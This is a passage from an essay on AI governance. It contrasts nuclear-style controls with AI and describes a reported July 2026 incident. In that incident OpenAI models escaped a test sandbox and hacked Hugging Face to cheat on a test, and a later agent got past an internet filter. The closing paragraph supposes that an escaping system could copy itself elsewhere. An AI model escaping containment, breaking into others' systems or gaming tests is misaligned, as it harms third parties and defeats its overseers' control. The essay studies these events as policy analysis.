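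Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why the nuclear institutions that Gates praised in 2023 would be hard to copy. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and possible to monitor. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best systems within months. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat controls on AI. Politicians and executives have still kept returning to the nuclear model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a licensing body like the one for American nuclear power stations. Gates now wants an international organisation with some features of nuclear inspections, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI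 transition* (2026).

Resilience also has a practical weakness, as its advocates admit. It requires legislatures, agencies and local services to prepare together, and they call the American government's response so far "underwhelming". Time to correct mistakes helps only if people use it, and predictions of how much time remains can quickly prove wrong. In July 2025 Brookings said there was "plenty of time" to align superintelligence with human values, because AI agents were nowhere near doing the research of an ordinary technician. Thirteen months later, Gates said that Anthropic's Claude Code was in a meaningful sense better at programming than he was.

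### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

One of AI's own smaller failures is a more direct test of how companies respond. Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* that two of OpenAI's models hacked their way out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and testing resources, to cheat on the test. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

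The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

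These pauses are evidence against the view that AI companies never slow down. OpenAI gave up time and probably money in a very competitive market. But it acted after another company had made the attack public, when its own reputation was at stake. No law required it or its rivals to stop. The optimist in *People will try to make ASI* predicted that small disasters would lead people to coordinate, and a voluntary pause by one company is only a small step towards that.

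The first round of corrections didn't prevent a second escape ten weeks later. In a field where failures are survivable, such a setback is a normal part of learning, and a third round may work better. Software companies needed many more attempts to deal with internet worms.

Surviving the breach is almost no evidence that people would survive a worse one, because it did not threaten many lives. The models were trying to get a better result on a test, and OpenAI could still shut them down a week after the attack. A system trying to stay out of human control could have used that week to copy itself to other computers, and pausing training at OpenAI would not have stopped the copies.
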